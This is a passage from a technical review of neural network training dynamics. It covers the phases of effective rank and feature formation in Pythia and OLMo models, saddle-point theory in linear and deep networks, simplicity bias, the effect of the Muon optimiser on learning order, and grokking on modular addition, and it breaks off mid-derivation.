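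Their version of effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance, which is proportional to the square of the singular value. This gives small directions less influence than Gowda and Mittal's version does. For singular values of 3 and 1, Gowda and Mittal's formula gives 1.75, while the variance-based one gives 1.38. Li and colleagues also fitted a power law to the variance λᵢ along the i-th largest direction:

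λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

At α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. A rise in α therefore means the variance is concentrating in fewer directions.

The loss fell almost steadily throughout pre-training, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. It first fell during learning-rate warm-up, when the representations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. The models produced very repetitive text at this stage. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model continued a sentence about a raindrop on parched earth by repeating the word "strong" over and over.

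The effective rank then grew two- to threefold, and in the Pythia models this expansion accompanied the learning of short phrases. To measure this learning, Li and colleagues took the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counted how often each token followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this stretch was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between these counts and the models' probabilities rose during the expansion and peaked near its end.

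In the compression phase, variance concentrated in the dominant directions again, and the correlation with phrase counts levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about this time, with most of the gain coming during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on connections across long stretches of text. The format may also contribute, since SciQ questions are multiple-choice with four options, while TriviaQA requires a model to produce the answer.

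This compression concerns variance, not information in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's sense, and it is doubtful that it causes the gain in ability. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the smallest Pythia model they tested, SciQ accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern. At least on this test, the answers therefore depend mostly on directions other than the ones where variance is concentrating. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

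The sequence can continue past three phases. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model went through further expansion and compression late in pre-training. Among the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoints that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, those with more pre-training had a higher effective rank.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a toy network with a linear layer and a linear readout. All three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The common classes separated first, and the representation then expanded as the network became more confident about them. When the rare classes finally separated, no spare dimensions remained, so the network reused existing directions, and the dominant one grew fastest. If either condition was missing, the compression phase disappeared. With squared error as the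 loss, the effective rank only rose and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies are very uneven and a vocabulary has far more tokens than a layer has dimensions. However, the toy network has no attention and cannot explain how a model learns to use longer stretches of text.

Later training changes the effective rank again. In an assistant model with 8 billion weights, it rose while the model learned to imitate example answers and to match human preferences between pairs of answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning raised the share of competition mathematics problems that the model solved within 16 attempts but lowered the share it solved within 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the model's answers.

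### When features form, and when they matter

Ge and colleagues used their crosscoder to follow individual features in the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The features already present in the random starting network weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training.

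Most features lasted once they had formed. They were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and stays until the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%. Ge and colleagues also found that a feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a feature that has not yet formed has a decoder column close to zero, and the direction of that column is mostly noise.

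Features that depend on more context tended to appear later. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If "Marie Curie" occurs early in a text, an induction feature responds to the next "Marie" and helps predict "Curie". Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 random features from the smaller model on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between complexity and when a feature peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak times.

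The loss was already falling fast before most of these features existed, while the models were learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Ge and colleagues liken the two stages to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's fitting and compression, but the resemblance is loose because, by Ge and colleagues' measure, the number of dimensions the features occupied shrank first and then grew.

To test whether the network used these features, Ge and colleagues gave the smaller model sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb, then removed either the top features or all the others. A few dozen features were enough to destroy or restore the preference at checkpoints throughout training. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came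 later. The largest contributor shifted among three of the features during training, so the model changed how it solved the task.

Bayazit and colleagues found a similar turnover after accuracy had stopped improving. They compared checkpoints of a Pythia model, a first-generation OLMo model and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They chose checkpoints at which either grammatical accuracy or the middle layer's activations had shifted. The Pythia model's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form rose from close to chance after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion.

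After 1 billion tokens, the features with the most effect on the verb included detectors for word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". After 286 billion, they included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many of the most important features mattered at only one of those two checkpoints. In BLOOM, features specific to one language were replaced by shared ones. The overlap between languages was much higher after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Bayazit and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which, as they note, does not strictly guarantee a causal effect. Their evidence for a causal effect is therefore somewhat weaker than evidence from removing the features would be.

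In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models, and matched features that responded to the same tokens. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. The study had no checkpoints within those first 1,000 steps.

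They then identified about 50 features in each model that stayed stable at four or more of the six checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. By step 1,000, 73% of these features were present in the model with 160 million weights and 59% in the model with 410 million. The definition favours early features, since one that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. Removing all the stable features from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally broad but less stable features, though the margins of error overlap. The gap was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

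From step 1,000 onward, the stable features responded to much the same tokens as they did at the end of training, but their directions took far longer to settle. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the features' directions in the finished model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose about as much as when they removed the features. The finished model therefore relied on directions it learned after step 1,000.

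### The readout and the phase diagram

The readout reorganises at about the time most features begin to form. In three Pythia models, He and colleagues found that their combined measure of change peaked between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). In the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, it peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (1% to 3% of the way through the first stage of pre-training), although that peak could not be distinguished from chance. In Pythia, simpler measures of how far the readout moved peaked slightly earlier, at checkpoints 256 and 512.

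During this period the readout weights also became organised by meaning. He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the readout weights of the smallest Pythia model. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start to 87% at the end, and for 33 of the categories the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000.

Early in training, the readout lagged behind the rest of the network. When He and colleagues took activations from step 256 of the Pythia model with 1 billion weights and decoded them with the readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.50. For activations from step 512, it fell by only 0.15. The evidence about individual readout features is less certain, because the finding that they decay early depends on including the checkpoints nearest the random start.

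Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, dated a change in how representations develop from one layer to the next. They described each document at each layer by two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)

d = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the document's average activation and that of other documents, C is the covariance of the activations within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A large u means documents are easy to tell apart. If the variation within a document is spread evenly over k directions, d equals k. If neural collapse occurred with documents in place of classes, u would go to infinity.

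The representations in eight trained models from five families settled in a small region around u = 1.08 and d = 117. In most of 156 networks with random weights, the representations drifted away from this region from layer to layer. Either the representations of different documents moved far apart and the variation within each document narrowed to a few directions, or the documents became indistinguishable and the variation within each spread over many directions.

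Song and colleagues then followed one Pythia model, with 1.4 billion weights, through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of its deep-layer states in the central region typical of trained models jumped from almost none to the vast majority. Over the same interval, a second measure, of how much each layer's change continues the previous layer's change, dropped to nearly zero. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, though they studied only one run. Position alone would have been misleading, because the untrained network's deep-layer states also lay in the same central region. The second measure showed that those states were only passing through it.

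### The dates compared

| Study | Model | Change | When | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | Deep layers enter the region typical of trained models | Steps 256–512 | 0.2–0.4% |
| He and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million to 6.9 billion | Readout reorganises most | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia, 160 and 410 million | Features turn over fastest | Steps 0–1,000 | 0–0.7% |
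| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion | Most features begin to form | Around step 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Pythia, several sizes | Effective rank collapses | During warm-up, which ends at step 1,430 | Within the first 1% |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion | Verb agreement rises from chance to over 90% | 128 million to 4 billion tokens (about steps 60–2,000) | 0.04–1.4% |
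| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Most induction features appear | Steps 10,000–100,000 | 7–70% |
| Bayazit and colleagues | OLMo, 1 billion | Accuracy and middle-layer activations shift | 2 to 33 billion tokens | 0.07–1.1% |
| He and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7 billion | Readout reorganises most | Steps 9,000–28,000 (about 40 to 120 billion tokens) | 1–3% of the first stage |

In Pythia, the geometry of the representations, the features and the readout all change a great deal before about step 2,000. Their timing agrees only loosely, because the only public checkpoints from step 256 to step 2,000 are at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (teys7007) retrains one of the small models with more frequent early checkpoints, because the public ones are too far apart to resolve a short period when the model does worse than chance at one task.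 The Pythia models were also trained on text in the same order, so finding a change at the same step in several model sizes is not fully independent confirmation.

OLMo 2 and Pythia reorganise their readouts at a similar share of training, but Pythia does so after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens and OLMo 2 after about 40 to 120 billion. The share of training is unlikely to determine the timing, since little about the early part of a run depends on how long the run will last. The two models differ in architecture, vocabulary and training recipe, any of which could explain the difference in token counts.

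Some of the reported dates differ because they refer to different things. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues finds that induction heads, the attention components that find the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, form at 1% to 2% of training. The induction features that Ge and colleagues report mostly appear after 7%. Both findings can be right, since a general copying mechanism could form first and the features that apply it to particular tokens could follow much more gradually. Attention to syntax, which emerges suddenly, and social stereotypes also appear at their own times, so a language model's representations don't all form at a single step.

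### Learning-rate warm-up and the early dates

Warm-up probably affects the pace of these changes, but its end does not seem to trigger them. In Pythia, the learning rate rises until step 1,430, which falls within the period when the readout reorganises. The other early changes do not coincide with that step. If the rate rises linearly, it was at only 18% to 36% of its peak when the deep layers of Song and colleagues' model changed, between steps 256 and 512. The collapse in effective rank does coincide with warm-up, but Li and colleagues' toy network goes through a comparable first phase even though its equations have a fixed learning rate.

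In the only direct test of warm-up, He and colleagues halved the warm-up of a small model, and the observed peak of its readout features did not move. This is weak evidence that warm-up has no effect. The shorter warm-up doubled the learning rate at every step up to 715. If that acts like speeding up the readout, where a fourfold increase halved the number of steps to the peak, the peak would move only from step 64 to about step 45. The nearest earlier checkpoint was at step 32, so the test could have missed this shift. The peak also came long before the window from step 512 to step 1,600 in the larger Pythia models, and none of these studies varied those models' warm-up.

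## Why are some features learned before others?

Learning-rate warm-up does not seem to determine which features form first, so the order probably depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. Researchers can calculate exactly how these three interact in one very simple network.

### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a linear network with two layers of weights. The hidden layer computes h = W₁x and the readout computes W₂h. A single layer with weights W₂W₁ would give the same outputs, but the extra layer changes how the network trains.

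The training data affect learning through the correlations between inputs and target outputs. A singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the correlation it accounts for.

Take a single pattern. Let p be the weight that carries it from the input to the hidden layer, and q the weight that carries it on to the output. The network reproduces the pattern with strength a = pq, and the loss is ½(s − pq)². Gradient descent then changes the two weights at the rates

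τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. When both are close to zero, both barely move, even though the error is as large as it will ever be. If p and q start equal, they stay equal, and the strength a = pq obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The derivation rests on several assumptions:

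- The network has no nonlinearity, and the loss is the squared error.
- Each step uses the gradient over the whole training set, and the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous.
- The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
- The hidden layer has room for every pattern, and each pattern starts in its own direction there, at right angles to the others, so that patterns do not interfere.
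- The starting weights are balanced (p = q) and small, so that a starts at a value a₀ between 0 and s.

Solving the equation gives the time that a pattern takes to reach strength a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

The time to reach half of the final strength, a = s/2, is (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀). With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes about 1.33τ and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 3.45τ. The table also shows both patterns with a₀ a thousand times smaller.

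| Strength s | Start a₀ | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 2.12τ | 2.49τ | 2.85τ |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.81τ | 6.91τ | 8.01τ |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s) ln 81, which does not depend on a₀. For the weaker pattern, the rise takes 2.20τ from either start, but the wait before it grows from 2.35τ to 5.81τ with the smaller one. A smaller start makes learning look more sudden because the same rise follows a longer plateau. It also separates the patterns more clearly, widening the gap between the end of one rise and the beginning of the next from 0.65τ to 2.96τ.

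*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that, with whitened inputs, every pattern in a network with a single layer of weights approaches its final strength exponentially and at the same rate. Starting from zero, both example patterns would reach half strength at 0.69τ, with no plateau. In a network with two layers, the delay and the order of learning both come from multiplying two weights that have to grow together.

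The same solution shows how a representation can change before the output does. The hidden activation for a pattern is proportional to √a, so it reaches half its final size when a is a quarter of s. The output takes another (τ/2s) ln 3 to reach half its final size, or 0.55τ for the weaker pattern.

Networks often learn broad distinctions before fine ones. In a simplified version of an example from the 2018 paper, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move and both plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. The distinction between animals and plants has strength √3, because the shared properties reinforce it, while the distinction between canary and salmon has strength 1. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the network half-learns the broader distinction at 2.15τ and the finer one at 3.45τ. Doimo saw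 a similar order in the ImageNet classifier, whose outputs separated animals from objects before individual classes formed clusters.

Saxe and colleagues also used simulations in 2013 to test how much the assumptions matter. Linear networks that started from small random weights still followed the formula fairly closely, even though the patterns interfere in these networks. A network with a tanh nonlinearity also did so on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the task.

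### From one saddle point to the next

The plateaus in the linear network occur near saddle points. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, but the loss still falls along some paths leading away. Gradient descent would stop if it landed exactly on one. The point p = q = 0 is an example. Changing either weight alone from there leaves the loss unchanged, but increasing both together lowers it. A network with the two example patterns passes near a second saddle point when it has learned the strong pattern but barely begun to learn the weak one. Researchers call this sequence saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

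Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why networks should learn simple solutions before complex ones. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until it can't improve further, and a second unit is added with all its incoming and outgoing weights at zero. For most common nonlinearities, the output doesn't change and the gradient of the loss stays zero, because changing only the new unit's incoming weights or only its outgoing weights has no effect on the output. The small network's best solution is therefore a stationary point of the larger network. It is usually a saddle point, since moving both sets of weights away from zero could reduce the loss.

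Paths also connect these saddle points. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit for the rest of training. More generally, weight space contains regions that training cannot leave, where a network of 100 units behaves like a network of one or two. In a transition, the network moves along such a region from a saddle point with h effective units to one with h + 1.

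The kind of unit added at each stage depends on the architecture. In linear networks, each stage adds a direction to the representation. In networks with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each stage adds a kink to the function the network computes. Convolutional networks add filters, and simplified attention layers add attention heads.

Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why one unit or direction gets ahead of the rest. In linear networks, the reason is that some patterns in the data are stronger than others. While the weights are near zero, those for a pattern of strength s grow like e^(st), where t is training time. If all weights start at about ε, then when the strongest pattern's weights reach about 1, the next pattern's weights are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For strengths of 3 and 1 and a start of 0.001, this is 0.01, so the network has learned essentially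 one pattern. For strengths of 3 and 2.7, it is 0.5, so the network learns the two patterns together rather than in separate stages.

In attention layers without the usual softmax step, some features are learned before others because of chance differences at initialization. The weights grow according to a rule like dv/dt = v², so the largest weight's lead over the others keeps growing. For example, if two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

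These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which the simulations confirmed. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because the largest random initial values are closer together when there are more of them, but had almost no effect in linear networks. Giving all patterns the same strength removed every plateau after the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

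The whole sequence occurs only if the network starts close to a region where it has fewer effective units than the task needs, and then leaves each saddle point along a region with only a few more effective units. Large random starting weights usually violate the first condition, and tanh networks can violate the second. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so at first the units' weights line up in one direction, as they would in a linear network. But units with proportional weights do not act as a single tanh unit, because tanh(2x) is not 2 tanh(x), so the network has no such region to follow to the next saddle point.

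Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss can also occur when the starting weights are large. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights confined to a few directions. The loss dropped exponentially at first, without a plateau, and later went through plateaus and sudden drops. Researchers often take an exponential loss curve as a sign of lazy training, in which features barely change, but this example shows that the curve alone is not enough evidence.

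These saddle points and regions have been proved to exist in deep networks too, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the movement between them only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt (2025) proved in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* that a network that starts close enough to a saddle point where some neurons have zero weights stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights remain small but settle into particular directions. In their experiments, the network then escaped to another saddle point of the same kind with more neurons active. They list proving that this pattern continues throughout training as an open problem.

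### How long the first plateau lasts in a deep network

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network takes to leave its first saddle point. They allowed smooth nonlinearities such as tanh and GELU, and let the first r layers start with small weights of size ε while the others started at ordinary size. The escape time is proportional to

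1/Γ if r = 1

(1/Γ) · ln(1/ε) if r = 2

(1/Γ) · ε^(−(r−2)) if r ≥ 3

where Γ is the length of the vector of correlations between the target and the inputs.

A chain of r equal small weights shows where the three cases come from. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other r − 1, so each weight w grows at a rate proportional to Γw^(r−1). With r = 2 this growth is exponential, as in the linear network. With more small layers, growth near zero is far slower. If escape means reaching w = 0.1, reducing the initial weight from 0.01 to 0.001 doubles the escape time for two small layers, multiplies it by 11 for three and by 101 for four. The total number of layers and the width affect only the constant of proportionality.

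Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They fixed the constant using one condition, then predicted escape times for other starting sizes and targets. The predictions closely matched the observed times. Because Γ comes straight from the training data, one can make these predictions before training starts.

In this theory, features can also begin to be learned together rather than one at a time. Rawal and DeWeese considered networks with a single output number, such as the bird classifier's score. The correlations between the inputs and that output form a single vector, however many features the target contains, and the network leaves the saddle point in the direction set by that vector. If the bird classifier started with small weights, bird and background would begin to influence its score together, in proportions set by the data. Separate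 departures from saddle points, like those in the linear network, require several outputs whose correlations with the inputs differ in strength.

Features can also delay each other. Their contributions to Γ add as vectors, so the contributions of two strong features that correlate with the target in opposite directions nearly cancel, which makes the plateau long. In simulations, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while measures that ignored the angles between the contributions were off by 38% to 49%. If the contributions cancel completely, Γ is zero and the formula no longer applies. The theory does not cover what the network learns after the first escape.

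### When individual neurons specialise

A network can also learn a lot before any single neuron represents a recognisable feature. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied a "student" network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape with fixed random weights. Each training step uses a fresh random input. Their theory applies when the number of neurons k and the number of inputs d are both large and similar.

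The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function, after a number of steps proportional to d/η, where η is the learning rate. It then learns the quadratic part, which depends on products of two inputs, after a number of steps proportional to d²/η. During both stages, the student's neurons match the teacher's only collectively, as a rotated mixture, and no student neuron resembles any particular teacher neuron more than expected by chance.

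Specialisation, in which single student neurons align with single teacher neurons, comes later. Its timing depends on r, the lowest degree above two that the nonlinearity contributes. At a fixed learning rate, the number of steps to specialisation grows roughly as k^(1 + r/2), where k is the width, apart from a logarithmic correction. Doubling the width makes specialisation take nearly six times as long for r = 3 and nearly eight times as long for r = 4. Simulations with up to 560 neurons matched the formula. With tanh, which has no quadratic part, the student skips the quadratic stage.

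Once the student has learned the quadratic part, its weight matrix equals a rotation of the teacher's. The weighted sums that enter the nonlinearity therefore have the same dot products before and after specialisation. Linear CKA depends only on dot products, so in this idealised case, CKA computed on those sums would not change when individual neurons start to represent individual features.

### What counts as simple

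"Simple patterns first" is a common summary of these results, but researchers use "simple" in several senses, and the evidence for each is different.

In one sense, a function is simple if it has low frequency, meaning that its output changes slowly as the input changes. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019) found that ReLU networks trained to fit sums of sine waves fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast waves had larger amplitudes. The strength of a pattern in the data therefore cannot fully explain this tendency, which is called spectral bias.

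Simplicity can also mean reliance on low-order statistics. First-order statistics are the averages of single inputs, second-order statistics describe pairs, and so on. In *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) compared classifiers trained on real images with classifiers trained on artificial data that shared only the averages and pairwise correlations of each class. Early in training, both performed similarly on real images. Later, the classifiers trained on real images did better because they had begun to use higher-order structure. This progression from lower-order to higher-order statistics is called distributional simplicity bias. The stages in Zhou and colleagues' student, from linear to quadratic to higher, are a theoretical counterpart.

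In language, the order of a statistic is the number of words it involves. A model that has learned only how common single words are might predict "the" after any text. If it has also learned which pairs are common, it can predict "York" after "New", but predicting "Year" instead after "Happy New" requires statistics involving at least three words. The Pythia models that Ge and colleagues studied first learned the frequencies of single tokens and pairs. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* (Rende et al., 2024) found that transformers trained on text stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while they were still learning interactions among many.

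Saddle points may partly explain why some features are learned before others. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied transformers that learn to predict each token from the last few, and showed that the gradient of the loss is nearly zero at solutions that use fewer of those tokens. A model could therefore stay near a two-token solution before it finds a three-token one. Their setting is artificial, though, and a model trained on ordinary text learns many such statistics at once.

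The remaining sense of simplicity is the one Zhang and colleagues use, the number of units needed to express a solution. Their theorems and simulations support it directly, but mostly in small networks. The number of units explains why the linear network learns patterns one at a time, but not which it learns first. Every pattern there needs exactly one unit, so all are equally simple, yet the network learns them in order of strength.

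The different senses of "simple" conflict most clearly for parity. Suppose each input is a list of D numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. Parity is simple by the count of units, since a network built with knowledge of which three numbers matter needs only a handful of units, whatever D is. It is not simple by the order of its statistics, because no single number or pair of numbers helps predict the label when the third can always flip it. It is also a high-frequency function, as changing any one of the three numbers reverses the label.

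In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) examined how hard such a function is to find. They measured a network's effective width, the number of distinct directions among the functions its hidden units compute. Under some simplifying assumptions, effective width multiplied by the number of training examples must reach roughly D² before the gradients reveal which three numbers matter. Doubling D therefore roughly quadruples the required product but doesn't enlarge the finished solution, so a function that needs few units is not necessarily learned early. Small experiments with D between 5 and 11 were consistent with this growth.

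Frequency and number of units can also give conflicting rankings of simplicity. A steep ramp between two flat stretches takes only two ReLU units but contains high frequencies. A gentle parabola contains mostly low frequencies, but a ReLU network needs many units to approximate it closely. Spectral bias therefore favours the function that needs more units. The order in which a network learns the two could also depend on how strongly each appears in the data and how large the network's initial weights are. The claim that a network learns a shortcut first because it is simple is therefore hard to test unless "simple" is defined in advance.

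### The optimiser can change the order

All the derivations so far assume gradient descent, but other training algorithms can follow different paths through the same loss surface. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4 because of its speed. Muon treats the update to each weight matrix as a set of directions, each with its own size, and makes the sizes approximately equal before taking the step.

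In the two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon makes p and q grow at a constant speed, regardless of the pattern's strength. If both start near zero and grow at speed 1, then a = t², and a pattern of strength s is fully learned at t = √s. The pattern of strength 1 finishes at t = 1 and the pattern of strength 3 at about t = 1.73. The two patterns grow together and the weak one finishes first, whereas gradient descent learned the strong one well before the weak one. Training is also faster because the network doesn't pass near the saddle points. Dragutinović and colleagues proved a similar result for simplified attention, where gradient descent activates one head at a time and the simplified Muon activates all of them at once.

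They then trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, adding to each a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Muon. When they later tested the networks on images in which the pixel and digit disagreed, the SGD network mostly classified by the digit and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was bright enough, the Muon network was more accurate on digits alone, because SGD then favoured the pixel as the stronger feature.

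Two further experiments suggest that learning everything at once can prevent a network from finding structure shared by different parts of a task. In one, a linear network was trained on a single simple mapping with seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With SGD, it handled the unseen combinations correctly, and its hidden layer used about four directions, as many as the mapping needed. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the unseen ones, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

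In the other experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not. These are small tasks with deliberate gaps in the training data, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test whether Muon has the same effect on large models. The experiments do show that the order of learning can also depend on the optimizer, not just on the data and architecture.

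### Large models

None of these theories predicts when a large language model will learn a particular feature. The linear formula needs a strength s for each feature, but a language model's features do not come from a single decomposition of input-output correlations. Rawal and DeWeese's Γ can be computed in advance, but it predicts only the time of the first escape, in a network with one output and small starting weights. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs. They also have connections that skip layers, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a transformer would add units at each stage.

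The training algorithm differs as well. Pythia and OLMo 2 used variants of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns first may not carry over unchanged to Adam. This is hard to check directly because large models tend to become unstable when trained with plain SGD.

So far, simplicity has only weakly predicted the order in which individual features are learned. In Ge and colleagues' study, a language model rated the complexity of features, and its ratings were only loosely related to when the features peaked. This test is not decisive, because the ratings may not match any of the senses of simplicity above. Still, it makes it unlikely that ranking features by apparent complexity would show when they are learned.

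The linear network also cannot lose a feature, because each strength a rises towards s and stays there. In contrast, the language models that Bayazit and colleagues studied replaced many of their important features. The theory also does not predict the late fall in effective rank that Li and colleagues measured, and their toy network did not show this fall when trained with squared error. A theory that explains why a network reorganises a solution that already works, including after it has fitted all its training data, must include something that keeps changing the weights when the error no longer does.

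## Why does a network reorganise after it has fitted its training data?

A network's weights can keep changing after it gives the right answer for every training example. Weight decay shrinks them at every step, and the loss is rarely exactly zero, so a small gradient remains. The clearest cases of reorganisation under these conditions come from grokking.

### Grokking on modular addition

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables generated by arithmetic rules. Some networks stayed at chance accuracy on unseen entries long after fitting the training entries, then reached perfect accuracy. This took more training when the training set was smaller.

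Modular addition has become the standard task. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) used p = 97, which gives 9,409 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them, using all the training pairs in every step. Such a network fits its training pairs within a few hundred steps, while its accuracy on the other pairs stays near chance, about 1%. In ten ordinary runs, this accuracy took a median of 19,950 steps to reach 95%.

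A network could fit its training pairs by storing each answer separately, but that would be no help with the other pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers do instead once they have grokked. The network places each number on a circle by encoding cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k. It then combines the two numbers using the identities

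cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

which amounts to rotating one point by the angle of the other. The score for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c = (a + b) mod p.

For 60 + 50 with p = 97, the correct answer is 13. At frequency k = 1, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998, a difference of only 0.002. At k = 30, 13 still scores 1, but 14 scores −0.36. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for 13 and 0.63 for 14. Grokked networks combine several frequencies in this way.

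Nanda and colleagues then measured the parts of this algorithm at earlier checkpoints. The Fourier structure grew gradually during the plateau, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy jumped when the structure was nearly complete, and the network removed its memorised answers afterwards. They called the three phases memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

Explanations of the delay have changed since the first reports. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed it to the norm of the weights (the length of the vector of all weights). Networks with large weights could fit the training data easily, but test loss was low only near a particular, smaller norm. They could produce grokking on images and text, and remove it from arithmetic tasks, by controlling the norm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later account by Varma and colleagues, in which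 a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights to produce the same scores. In 2026, researchers examined more specifically what determines the length of the delay, and whether the representation has to change at all.

### How fast weight decay acts

Suppose the gradient of the loss is zero and only weight decay acts. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, so it multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)². After t steps,

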